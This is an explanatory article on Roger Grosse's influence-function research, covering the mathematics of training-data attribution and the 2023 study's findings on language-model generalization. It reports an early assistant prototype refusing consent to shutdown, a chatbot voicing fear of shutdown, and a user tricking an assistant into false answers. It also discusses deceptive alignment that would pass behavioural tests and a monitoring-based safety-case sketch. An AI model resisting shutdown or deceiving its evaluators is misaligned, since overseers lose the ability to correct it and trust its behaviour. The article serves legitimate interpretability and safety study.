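# Roger Grosse's research on influence functions and how language models generalize

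## Roger Grosse's role and public case for interpretability

Roger Grosse is a computer scientist who is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His work at Anthropic concerns training data attribution, which covers methods for estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The central publication from this work is *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, which Anthropic released in August 2023. The paper applied influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training). An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly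 more.

The work starts from the question of why language models produce odd outputs. In a December talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described an exchange with an early prototype of Claude. The user said that an experiment was over and asked the model to consent to being shut down. The model replied that it did not consent, that it enjoyed living and learning, and that it would like to continue. The same reply could have come from copying a passage in the training text, or from imitating the science-fiction theme of a machine that fears being switched off, without repeating any one story. It could also have come from something like a goal of staying in existence, acquired in training, which would affect the model's behavior in other situations too.

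Grosse was concerned that a model's stated wish to survive could shape its actions much later, because whatever a model writes becomes input to the rest of its reasoning. He did not think the prototype could prevent a shutdown.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then turns the pretrained model into, for example, an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers choose the training procedure but do not write the resulting behaviour, which is why alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values, is a research problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines interpretability as the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, rather than only observing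 its outputs.

### Positions in Toronto and at Anthropic

Grosse studied how neural networks train before he turned to AI safety. He earned a doctorate at MIT in 2014, spent two years at Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher, and worked on training speed, generalization and uncertainty estimation, according to his biography for *On the origin of rogue AI*, an October 2024 seminar. The key approximation in the 2023 paper descends from K-FAC, a method that Martens and Grosse published in 2015 to speed up training. In an interview with University of Toronto Magazine, apparently from 2024, Grosse said he had long accepted the argument that very powerful AI would probably end badly, but had thought such systems were far away. He added that in 2019 he would still have said that deep learning "can't reason".

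Sources differ slightly on how Grosse's position at Anthropic began. A biography for a Stanford talk, *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, lists him on the company's technical staff from 2022, but in the December 2023 talk he said he worked there "as a visiting researcher". The paper lists his affiliation as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute where he is a founding member.

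Grosse became Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society after the influence-function paper. The five-year appointment, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* dates to 2024–29, is at a Toronto institute that studies the social effects of technology. Also in 2024, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences made Grosse an AI2050 Senior Fellow. His project, as described in Schmidt Sciences' profile *Roger Grosse*, addresses two problems: working out which properties of a model a given stage of training has changed, and finding rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or at least bounding their probability.

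*AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, the University of Toronto's announcement of the chair, includes Grosse's case for keeping a university post alongside a company one. He argued that academia can ask more fundamental questions and do work that "might not be directly on a company's critical path" yet would help safety efforts at many organizations. The 2023 paper only partly supports this argument. Much of its theory came out of the doctoral research of Juhan Bae, one of Grosse's students, but the study also needed resources that a university group would have struggled to supply: models of 52 billion parameters, their training text, and infrastructure that Anthropic's Nelson Elhage built.

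### Why outputs alone do not settle the question

Researchers usually study a model by putting it in many situations and reading what it produces. In the December talk, Grosse objected that the relationship between how a model thinks and what it says is very indirect. The paper illustrates this with a range of cases. For example, a model that correctly solves a mathematics problem might have memorized a near-identical one, or it might have a method that would carry over to new problems. The difference has a large effect on forecasts of AI progress and the choice of alignment methods.

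More samples of a model's behaviour help up to a point. If a model solves a problem with the numbers changed and the story reworded, verbatim recall becomes a poor explanation. But more samples would not expose a deceptively aligned model, which acts aligned without being so. In Grosse and colleagues' example, the model gives the answers a user would expect from "an unthreatening and moderately intelligent AI" but lacks the values those answers suggest. It would pass a behavioural test because it had chosen its answers to pass. Grosse and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of 2023, though hard to rule out directly. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the standard behavioural safety measures, including training on human feedback and adversarial testing, are not robust to deceptive alignment.

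The argument therefore needs another kind of evidence, and Grosse proposes looking at where the behaviour came from. The shutdown reply and its prompt become the query, the text whose training sources a researcher wants to find. Each training text then receives an influence score, which estimates how much adding one more copy of that text would change the log-probability of the reply. The competing explanations predict different highest-scoring texts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a post that accompanied the paper, sets out two of these predictions. If the model splices training passages together, the top texts should express nearly the same thoughts as the reply. If they resemble it only in theme, the model has probably acquired some higher-level concept. For the shutdown reply, the largest model's top texts were related by theme, and a scene about the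 fictional computer Hal ranked first.

A goal learned in training is harder to place in this scheme. In the magazine interview, Grosse discussed a similar incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist it was afraid of being shut down. Grosse did not believe the chatbot was conscious or really afraid, and thought something in its training data had probably prompted the remark. If the output resembled the data only in theme, that would suggest the system was "emulating" what it had read. Grosse said it would be "much more concerning" if part of the training procedure rewarded self-preservation and a survival instinct resulted. He also thought people can sensibly discuss an AI system's goals without claiming that it is conscious, since a model may behave as if it had a goal that nobody programmed in.

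### Working down from behaviour and up from circuits

Training data attribution is an unusual way to try to see inside a network, because most research with that aim starts from the network's parts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model by working out what its individual units and circuits compute. An early success was the discovery of the induction head, a small mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in a text. Grosse called mechanistic interpretability a bottom-up approach. He said it would be "amazing if this works" and described the goal of understanding the whole computation as very ambitious. As of 2023, researchers had mostly applied it to small, simplified networks, and explaining a behavior like role-play would have required reverse-engineering a computation across billions of parameters.

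Grosse's own approach is top-down. He starts with a behaviour that already seems interesting in a large model, asks which training texts contributed to it, and then asks what the model learned from those texts. This lets researchers study reasoning and role-playing, which appear only at large scale, directly in large models without first understanding every component. The contrast with bottom-up methods has weakened somewhat since 2023. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features (internal patterns that stand for a recognizable concept) from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024, so size alone no longer prevents researchers from applying bottom-up methods to the models people use. They still leave open whether such features provide a complete explanation.

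Grosse presented the two approaches as complementary. Anthropic wrote in its post that they "should meet in the middle", and Grosse described in the December talk how that might happen. Once a search finds the influential texts, researchers can check which parameter matrices those texts modify, which units change, and which circuits are involved. The influence calculation already helps with this because it divides each text's influence among the network's layers.

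By 2026 other groups were connecting training-data attribution with interpretability. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) restricts the influence calculation to the parameters of particular components, including induction heads, to identify which data produced a mechanism rather than an answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) attribute behaviour to training data through interpretable directions inside the model, partly because conventional influence functions depend on single test examples. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies refusals in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. It builds a simple linear summary of how internal features relate to the model's tendency to refuse, then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples shifts that summary. Its premise, almost the reverse of Grosse's argument, is that knowing the internal structure is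 not enough, because one also wants to know which data caused it.

### Does a source reveal a motive?

The most serious objection to Grosse's case is that knowing where a behaviour came from does not necessarily explain what produces it now. Suppose the scene with the lonely computer did make the shutdown reply more likely. It might have taught the model how machines talk in fiction, a skill the model uses when a prompt resembles fiction. Or it might have strengthened a general disposition towards self-preservation that would appear in quite different settings. The influence score could be the same in both cases, because it measures the data's effect on the answer without describing the computation that produces the answer. The objection bears on the paper's interpretation that role-playing comes from "imitation rather than sophisticated planning". The sources did describe similar behaviour,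 but a model that plans could also have learned from such descriptions.

A second gap is easier to overlook. The prototype that declined to be shut down was a fine-tuned assistant, whereas the influence calculations used pretrained models and pretraining text. The kind of survival instinct Grosse described to the magazine, one rewarded by the training procedure, would most naturally arise in fine-tuning. Even if such an instinct existed, the 2023 search could not have traced it to that stage. The study was therefore much better able to distinguish copying from thematic imitation than to distinguish either from a trained goal, the possibility that worries Grosse most.

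Grosse conceded most of this. The paper lists among its limitations that it studied only pretrained models, and it says influence functions probably miss the formation of complex circuits because they describe only small changes around the trained model. In the talk, Grosse said that researchers ultimately need to understand fine-tuning, since a model that schemed against people would probably do so as an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. He replies to the gap between source and mechanism by saying that attribution comes before mechanism. The first of four research questions on his homepage is how to efficiently find the training examples responsible for a surprising behaviour, "so that we can then investigate the detailed mechanisms".

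This is a good answer to a narrower question than the one about the shutdown reply. It uses attribution to decide where to look and to rule out some explanations, especially verbatim copying, but leaves motive to other tools. The 2026 work suggests that researchers can trace a path from training data to mechanism for induction heads and refusals. A self-preservation goal, if a model had one, would presumably be spread over far more of the network, and researchers don't know in advance what it would look like.

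### The public case from the early profile to 2026

Grosse's interest in such tools is older than the paper. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Roger Grosse* is undated but comes from his years as an assistant professor. In it Grosse wrote that humanity had made dangerous technologies before, but none that "deliberately pursued long-term goals" at odds with its own. The profile lists "better tools for understanding neural networks" as one of four research directions, without elaborating. By March 2023 this direction had become a specific programme. The abstract for a Cambridge seminar, *Studying Neural Net Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023), opens with the question of how to trace surprising behaviours back to training data.

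After the paper, Grosse's statements focused more on where bad goals might come from and what would count as proof that a model lacks them. He addressed the origin of goals at the October 2024 seminar, noting that classical arguments for catastrophic risk assumed idealized long-term planners, which seem to have little in common with language models. He hypothesized that pretraining makes complex behaviours more compressible, so that a small change is enough to specify one. A search that tries variations and keeps whatever scores well could then gradually reach such behaviours. These might include reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task) or consequentialism (choosing actions for their results). If that is right, imitation and goal-pursuit are less separate than the question about the shutdown reply implies. Pretraining would supply the behaviour as something to imitate,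 and later selection could turn it into a lasting tendency.

At a panel discussion on AI safety, held after his appointment to the chair, Grosse said that early reasoning about AI risk came more from philosophy than from science fiction, because thought experiments were all anyone had before the systems existed. He asked for more than argument when models have potentially catastrophic capabilities. "Developers saying, 'Trust us' is not sufficient," he said, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*.

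"Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components", which Grosse published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2024, considers what might be sufficient for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given environment. ASL-4 is one of the risk levels in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components*, a forum post about the text, one of the sketches is based on mechanistic interpretability. The post also quotes Grosse's warning that none of the three "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". In the interpretability sketch, developers watch for internal features of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If those features activate more than a handful of times in use, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

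In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find a feature that, by definition, almost never activates in ordinary use. Someone defending the sketch agreed that this was an open problem, but suggested that a combination of features might work better than any single one: harmful intent is active, and nothing marks the thought as a fictional character's. The shutdown reply raises the same puzzle, though not in terms of the model's internals.

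Grosse's current agenda continues both lines of work. The other three questions on the homepage concern how to assure the safety of systems capable of strategic deception, how to get reliable information from models that their developers do not fully trust, and how to remove dangerous information from a trained model. On the mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, Grosse proposes using attribution to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour. In the abstract of a Cambridge seminar of March 2026, *Efficient Retrieval of Influential LLM Training Examples* (Grosse, 2026), Grosse describes attribution as a way to see into models' "opaque reasoning" and to help understand subtle changes of persona. Grosse acknowledges there that an algorithm both accurate and scalable "has remained an elusive goal", and proposes separating the task of accurately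 estimating a training example's causal effect from that of finding the highest-scoring examples without a search that requires too much compute.

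## How the influence of a training text is calculated

An influence score estimates the effect of adding one more copy of a text to the training data and training the model again. Anthropic called measuring this effect directly "prohibitively expensive", because every candidate text would need its own training run. Influence functions replace the retraining with a derivative. Grosse's 2026 distinction between estimating a text's effect and searching for the texts with the largest effects also fits the 2023 calculation, where each task had its own obstacle.

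### The classical formula

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in 1974, when researchers in robust statistics wanted to know whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. In the classical setting, training finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss J over N training texts. For a language model, the loss L on a text is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually occur in it. If one text z receives an extra weight ε, the best parameters become a function of that weight:

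θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the trained model, θ₀, and ε = 1/N corresponds to one added copy of the text. The gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) must be zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ/dε shows how the parameters start to move as the text gains weight, and the chain rule converts that movement into an effect on any quantity f:

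influence of z on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Grosse and colleagues define f as the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. The query gradient, ∇f, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. The training gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which the loss on the training text rises fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction because training lowers the loss.

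The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, stands between the two gradients in the formula. Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training points. If a text pushes the parameters in a direction where the loss curves steeply, even a small change soon raises the loss on the rest of the data, so the text has little effect. In a flat direction, the same push moves the parameters much further. Koh and Liang showed that this matters even for a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, although many of them did harm.

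### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The loss curves with strength 4 along the first and is completely flat along the second, so the curvature matrix is diag(4, 0). Nobody can invert a matrix with a zero there, so the usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to each diagonal entry. With a damping of 0.2 the entries become 4.2 and 0.2. The query gradient is (1, 1), and two training texts compete:

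| Text | Loss gradient | Plain gradient product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, −1) | 3 | 2/4.2 + 1/0.2 ≈ 5.48 |
| B | (−4, 0) | 4 | 4/4.2 ≈ 0.95 |

The plain product of the two gradients (with the sign reversed) ranks B first, but the influence formula ranks A first by a wide margin. B's gradient is large along the first parameter, where a change would raise the loss on the other data. A's gradient is half as large there, but it also has a small component along the second parameter, which can change without raising that loss. This small component accounts for 5.00 of A's influence score of 5.48.

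The result depends on the damping. Any value above 4 would put B back in first place, and as the damping grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain product. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. The average here is 2, so their rule would also give 0.2.

These numbers are rates of change per unit of added weight. Dividing them by N, the number of training texts, gives the effect of one extra copy. With a million training texts, another copy of A would raise the answer's log-probability by about 0.0000055. The scores that Grosse and colleagues report already give the effect of one copy, so a score of 1 means that one extra copy multiplies the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7.

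### Why the classical formula fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that a single set of parameters is best and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the changes predicted for such models closely matched the results of removing a point and retraining. Large neural networks meet neither condition. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so there is no single optimum and H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the loss at that point may curve downwards in some directions.

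Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, a paper on which Grosse was the senior author, broke the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, whereas real retraining starts afresh and may reach a different optimum.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
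- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. Retraining then changes the model mostly by training it for longer, whatever text is missing.
- Linearization error comes from using a straight line to approximate a curved response.
- Solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they tried. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates were fairly accurate answers to a question other than the one people had assumed, and they wrote down an objective that makes this question precise. Its solution is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

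θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ D(outputs at θ, outputs at θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term replaces the training loss with a Bregman divergence, D, which is the loss at the new outputs minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old outputs. For the usual language-model loss, this amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the true next tokens. The middle term gives the text extra weight, and the last term, with damping strength λ, keeps the parameters close to their earlier values. Barez and colleagues note that the divergence and the distance penalty are never negative and are both zero at θ₀. The trained parameters are therefore an optimum of the new objective, even if training stopped halfway.

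Applying the earlier derivation to this objective gives almost the same formula, with H replaced by G + λI:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. Researchers had already been using this damped matrix in place of H for convenience. *Steering by Influence* (2026) summarizes the newer interpretation that the damped formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to the classical influence.

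Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three targets on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The Pearson correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
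| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations based on twenty deletions are noisy, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. Agreement on rank order, which matters more for finding the top texts, varied more between networks. It reached 0.99 for two of them but only 0.52 for LeNet.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is often a better target than retraining, because the effect of longer training is only a nuisance to someone who wants to know what a single example did. This is convincing for the non-convergence gap, but less so for the warm-start gap. Someone who asks whether science fiction taught a model to plead for its survival probably wants a comparison with a model that never read the stories, rather than with a finished model nudged slightly away from them. Retraining is also an awkward standard. Sindlinger,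 Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the effect of leaving out one example varies a lot with the randomness of training, and that it tends to miss effects that belong to groups of examples.

### Making the curvature matrix manageable

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, but the calculation needs only the product of G's inverse with the query gradient, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP). A researcher computes the IHVP once for each query and reuses it for every training text, multiplying it by that text's gradient.

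Koh and Liang approximated the IHVP with LiSSA, an algorithm that repeatedly improves a guess using small samples of the training data. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and has to start again for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead started from K-FAC, Martens and Grosse's 2015 method, and built a compressed version of G that they could invert directly.

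K-FAC makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the layers of the network are independent, so the entries of G linking different layers are zero and G splits into one block per layer. The second is that, within a layer, the activations coming into the weights are statistically independent of the error signals coming back from the layer's output. Because the gradient for a weight is the product of an activation and an error signal, each block is then a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, A for the activations and S for the error signals. The inverse of the block is the Kronecker product of the inverses of A and S.

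A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block would have 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have only 17 million. Estimating S requires sampling the next tokens from the model's predictions rather than taking them from the training text, because the true tokens would produce a different matrix with worse properties.

The independence assumption is not really true, and EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects part of the resulting error. Any curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and a curvature along each (its eigenvalues). K-FAC computes both from A and S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, which adds only 4 million numbers in the example above. Damping then only requires adding λ to every eigenvalue.

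The correction also helped Grosse and colleagues with a difficulty specific to transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, and those terms may be correlated. They fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with the exact summed gradients. For the 52-billion-parameter model this took too much memory, so they split A and S into two blocks each, which slightly reduced accuracy when they tested it on a smaller model.

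In the December talk, Grosse said the team had at first thought of EK-FAC as "a kind of naive baseline", too fast to be accurate. Later studies found mixed results on how much the eigenvalue correction helps. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the error that each simplification adds in small networks trained to recognize 8-by-8-pixel digits. In networks with eight layers, dropping the eigenvalue correction accounted for about 60% of the total curvature error after 10 passes through the data and 41% after 1,000. More accurate curvature approximations generally gave better influence estimates. But Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the correction in GPT-2-type language models and used plain K-FAC. They had compressed the gradients first, which may have hidden a difference. Hong and colleagues also observed that EK-FAC cannot fix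 directions that K-FAC got wrong, and that these directions get worse as networks get deeper.

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. They said they did this for simplicity, and noted that MLP layers hold most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which applied the same method, gives the stronger reason that EK-FAC influence is not properly defined for attention layers. The scores therefore leave out anything a text taught the model through its attention layers.

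### Searching the training text

With the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) solved, most of the remaining computation was in the search for influential training texts. Scoring the whole pretraining corpus requires a gradient for every text, which takes as much computation as pretraining did, and a naive search would repeat this for each query.

Grosse and colleagues first tried to shorten the list of candidates with TF-IDF, a standard document retrieval method that scores a document by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring texts for each query and computed influence only for those. This took little compute, but it favored texts that shared wording with the query, which biased the test of whether the model was copying. If the model had learned the shutdown reply from stories with a similar theme and different wording,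 the filter would tend to discard those stories and leave the ones that supported verbatim copying. Grosse said in the talk that the approach "turned out to be unworkable" for this reason.

The alternative was to scan unfiltered text for many queries at once. The gradient of a training text does not depend on the query, so it can be computed once and used for a whole batch of queries, provided that all their IHVPs fit in memory. Each IHVP is as large as the set of parameters it covers, so only a few would normally fit. Grosse and colleagues compressed each one into a matrix of rank 32, which reduces the storage for the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs from 4 million numbers to 160,000. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed and full versions gave nearly the same influence scores. In the paper, they estimate that a single scan could handle hundreds of queries this way,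 while in the talk Grosse described batches of about 50.

The team still used TF-IDF in a smaller role, to judge how much text to search. They estimated how much unfiltered text they would have to scan to find ten texts as influential as the filter's top ten. The estimate was around 5 million texts for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million, each 512 tokens long. This was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some texts with even higher scores.

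### Splitting a score by layer and token

K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as independent, so a text's influence is the sum of its influences through each layer. If the two parameters in the earlier example belonged to different layers, 0.48 of text A's score would come from one layer and 5.00 from the other. The score divides this neatly partly because the approximation leaves out interactions between layers.

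The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so each layer's share of the influence can be divided further by token. These token scores need careful interpretation because the gradient at one token also depends on earlier tokens, through the activations, and on later ones, through the error signals. High influence at a comma may only mean that the network gathers information there. The scores are also shifted back by one position. If "George" is the informative word in "President George Washington", the score falls on "President", where the model predicts "George".

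Grosse and colleagues also tried a more direct version that estimates the effect of removing a single token, either from the model's input or from what it has to predict. For the prompt "Water is composed of", the simple split of influence among tokens gave high influence to the word "of" in the top training text. The more direct version picked out "water" among the words the model reads and "hydrogen" among those it predicts. They found the simple split useful for locating the relevant sentence or passage, but learned little from whether an individual token had a positive or negative score.

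### Testing the estimates against the PBRF

Because retraining was impractical, Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC's estimates against the PBRF. They trained small networks on two regression datasets and three image datasets, chose a test example, and estimated the influence of 500 random training points on its loss. They then optimized the PBRF objective directly for comparison, and repeated the procedure for 10 test examples. A similar test used an 810-million-parameter language model and five queries, including the shutdown reply. They also compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the plain gradient product, which ignores curvature.

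On every task, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than the plain gradient product. EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA over 10 measurements, even including the time to fit the curvature matrix. For the 810-million-parameter model, the texts ranked highest by EK-FAC shared obvious wording with the query, whereas those ranked highest by the plain gradient product had no noticeable connection to it.

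This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, but weaker evidence about the searches in the largest model. The team could not be confident of solving the PBRF objective accurately for a language model, so they used reference values from a long but approximate optimization. They did not run the test on the 52-billion-parameter model. A correlation over 500 random texts also mostly reflects ordinary texts, while the paper's conclusions rest on the few highest-scoring texts out of 10 million.

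The gap between the PBRF and training itself is larger. Grosse and colleagues state that they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand. Even if the calculation matched the PBRF perfectly, this would show only that it predicts how a finished model responds to a small change in its training objective. Separate experiments are needed to test whether that response also predicts the result of retraining.

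### Why the formula can miss new circuits

The formula cannot capture some kinds of learning, even when it is computed exactly. If an output equals the product of two weights in different layers, and both weights are currently zero, changing either one alone has no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, and every text has zero influence through these weights. Changing both together would change the output, but a linear approximation around the current parameters cannot represent that effect. The assumption that layers are independent also discards interactions between them.

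Real circuits often have this structure. An induction head, for example, needs several parameter matrices to change in coordination, and Grosse and colleagues say the Gauss-Newton approximation is "inherently incapable" of modelling how one forms. Induction heads also consist largely of attention weights, which the 2023 calculation held fixed. A text that helped build a circuit early in pretraining may have a negligible score at the end, because the finished model already has the circuit and another copy of the text would barely change it.

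## What the 2023 study found in the training data

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They scanned millions of pretraining texts and looked only at those that made an answer more likely. Their queries ranged from one-line facts (what water is composed of) to arithmetic, code, translation and role-play. They also wrote texts about invented people and substances and calculated how much influence those would have. By changing a single feature of these texts at a time, they could test one of the patterns they had found in the real texts.

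The fine-tuned assistant that gave the shutdown reply and many of the other long answers was larger than any of the four models. Because the results changed so much with model size, Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far the findings applied to the assistant. The scans can show how a reply became possible before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

### From shared words to shared themes

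The most consistent result was that the top texts changed with model size. For the shutdown reply, the smallest model's top 20 texts all shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in America after independence, and another was about an Israeli government that had lost its majority. The largest model's top text was the scene with Hal, followed by a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

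The rest of the largest model's top ten is more mixed. Four of the ten texts feature an artificial mind: the Hal scene, a list of stock chatbot replies about emotions, a story about a digital assistant that freezes its owner's bank cards for his own good, and a thread in which a machine from space answers questions. Two others have a looser link to the query, one through an alien deciding whether people may live and one through an argument about consent to medical procedures. A polemic about a US intelligence report and an account of a truck dealer who lost $40,000 have no obvious link to it. The team described the influential texts as largely science fiction about humanlike AI, which overstates the pattern, at least in the ten they printed.

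The influential training texts for arithmetic changed with model size in the same way. One query asked how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, the influential text came from a lawsuit over an elevator accident and repeatedly mentioned clips. For the largest model, the top text worked through a trigonometry problem, and the second explained, with step-by-step sums, why people tend to have fewer friends than their friends do. Another query was a binary search program with single-letter variable names. The influential text for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of those for the largest model was a binary search in a different programming language.

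In another conversation, a user had persuaded the assistant to give false answers, and it described Justin Bieber's record as prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's 50 most influential training texts all contained keywords from the answer, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The contrast was weaker for simple facts. Even the smallest model's texts often contained the answer to a query about how economists measure inflation.

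### How the team chose its examples

The main text does not always print the top-ranked examples. For the largest model, it shows the fourth-ranked result for the query about paperclips, the third for the query about binary search and the second for the query about Natalia's clips. Grosse and colleagues disclose this and print the skipped texts in an appendix. They also left out texts whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether the influence of these texts was an error or a real effect. If some of it was real, the filter made the texts that influenced the model look more relevant than they were.

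Through Surge AI, the team asked crowdworkers to summarize the six top-ranked texts for each of seven queries at three model sizes, and to describe how each text related to the query. The shutdown and paperclip queries were not included. The workers found most of the texts relevant, but they had been told that the texts might have influenced a chatbot and that some links might be subtle. They saw no random texts for comparison. One worker linked website code to a question about babysitting pay because the code contained dollar signs.

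Some of the workers' notes contradict the main trend. For the query about the first US president, four of the smallest model's six texts mentioned George Washington, compared with two of the largest model's. For the babysitting question, the smallest model's top text was about German politics and scored 9.9. Taken literally, that score means one extra copy of the text would make the answer about 20,000 times more likely. An unrelated text could hardly do that, so some of the small model's highest scores are probably errors. The workers' lists include the very sparse matches, which may explain some of these oddities.

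### Influence across languages and layers

The team tested whether English texts influence answers in Korean and Turkish, since shared wording is a poor explanation for influence across languages. They took the ten English texts that most influenced the shutdown reply, and another ten for the composition of water, and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same queries. The English texts had almost no influence on the translated answers in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. In the December talk, Grosse said that for the shutdown reply, the influence in the largest model was "just as strong" as within English. The experiment shows that large models can transfer what they learn between languages, but two queries are too few to tell how often they do.

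The team also found that the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model contributed about equally to influence, on average, across the top 500 texts for each of 50 queries. But the balance varied by query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorized quotations, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. For the role-playing answers, it was also mainly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones.

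The team reranked the top 10,000 texts using a third of the network's layers at a time to see what each third contributed. One query was an answer in which the assistant wanted to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". The top text for the upper layers was business advice containing that phrase. The top text for the middle layers was an essay arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its own off switch. For the inflation query, the middle layers' top text discussed several economic indicators without naming the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer. These are single examples, but they suggest that earlier studies limited to a network's final layer would have missed the more abstract links.

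### Many sources and little copying

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure of how concentrated the influence was, because it ignores texts that made the answer less likely. For most queries, the highest influence scores followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

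Even the top texts had small individual effects. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries the team plotted had a text scoring above 1. A score of 0.1 means that one extra copy of the text multiplies the probability of the whole answer by e^0.1, making it about 10% more likely. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty would take about 138 such texts, if their effects added up. The team concluded from the low scores that the model had learned these answers from many texts together.

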